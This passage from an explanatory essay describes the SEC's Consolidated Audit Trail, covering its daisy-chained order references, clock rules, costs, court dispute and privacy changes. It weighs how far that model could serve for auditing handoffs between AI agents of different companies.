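American securities regulators faced a similar problem with share trading. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Each exchange had its own records, in its own format, and the regulators' joint report on the flash crash took almost five months. In July 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 613, which ordered the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, to build a Consolidated Audit Trail. The trail covers orders for American shares and listed options from when a broker receives them until they are executed or cancelled.

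Rule 613 allows either one identifier for an order or a series of identifiers that the central system can link. The exchanges' plan uses a series, which the industry calls a daisy chain. Each firm numbers the order in its own way, and when it passes the order on, both sender and receiver report the same routing reference. With made-up numbers, one order might produce these reports:

| Report from | Own order number | Reference on arrival | Reference on departure |
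|---|---|---|---|
| First broker | A17 | None | R5 |
| Second broker | B40 | R5 | R9 |
| Exchange | X82 | R9 | None |

The system matches the two reports of R5 and the two reports of R9, then gives the whole chain a single identifier, so no broker has to adopt another's numbering. The references work much like the parent identifiers in a trace, except that both sides must report them. Firms report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. If the second broker leaves out R5, the system finds an order that was reported as sent but not as received, and the firm has until the third trading day to correct its report. An auditor of the board packet finds the same kind of gap months later, if at all.

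Exchanges must keep their computer clocks within 100 microseconds of the national standard, while times that people record by hand may be off by up to a second. Brokers must keep their computer clocks within 50 milliseconds of the standard, so two brokers' clocks can differ by at most 100 milliseconds. Under that rule, an auditor could have settled whether Alice's approval came before the first notice, because the two entries were 300 milliseconds apart.

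#### The price, in money and privacy

When the SEC approved the plan in November 2016, it estimated that the trail would cost the industry about $2.4 billion to set up and $1.7 billion a year after that. Most of this was the firms' own reporting costs. The central system alone had a budget of roughly $250 million for 2025. By the time brokers began reporting in June 2020, a decade after the crash, the exchanges had replaced the first contractor.

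The dispute over who pays reached the courts. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that divided the central costs of each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA, and let the exchanges and FINRA pass their share on to brokers. The federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the order in July 2025. It found the SEC had not justified letting brokers bear the whole cost and had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

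Personal data caused as much trouble, because the original plan would have gathered customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers in one place. In 2020 the SEC allowed firms to leave out the social security numbers. Firms now send a transformed version of each number, which a separate part of the system transforms again into a customer identifier. In February 2025 the SEC also exempted firms from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most individuals. Regulators can still use the identifier to follow one customer across brokers, and they ask a broker for the name when they need it. Only regulators may use the data, and only for regulatory purposes.

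At the end of 2025 the trail was still running, and the SEC was reconsidering how much data the trail should collect and who should pay for it.

#### Where the comparison with agents fails

The SEC could order every broker to report because anyone who runs a brokerage in the United States must register. No regulator has a list of the companies whose agents might work on a board packet, and several of those companies may be in countries with different laws. A regulator can notice when a registered broker fails to report, but not when a vendor it doesn't know about does.

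A broker can also do only a few things with an order: receive, route, change, cancel or execute it. Each of these events has set fields for price, quantity and time. An agent can do almost anything software can, and some of the important information is in free text. Even in share trading, links are harder to keep when a broker combines several customers' orders into one large order, and that case is much simpler than a drafting agent blending a query result with last quarter's packet.

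The privacy solution doesn't work well for AI agents either. The trail can omit a customer's name because an order means the same without it. But if a company removed every name and figure from the agents' instructions and replies, an auditor would often lose the evidence she was looking for.

The daisy chain doesn't require the SEC's powers. Two companies can agree to log the same reference whenever one's agent passes work to the other's, compare their lists every morning and investigate any references that don't match. Comparing the orchestrator's and the workflow service's lists this way could have exposed a missing or repeated request on 7 October, while both logs still existed.
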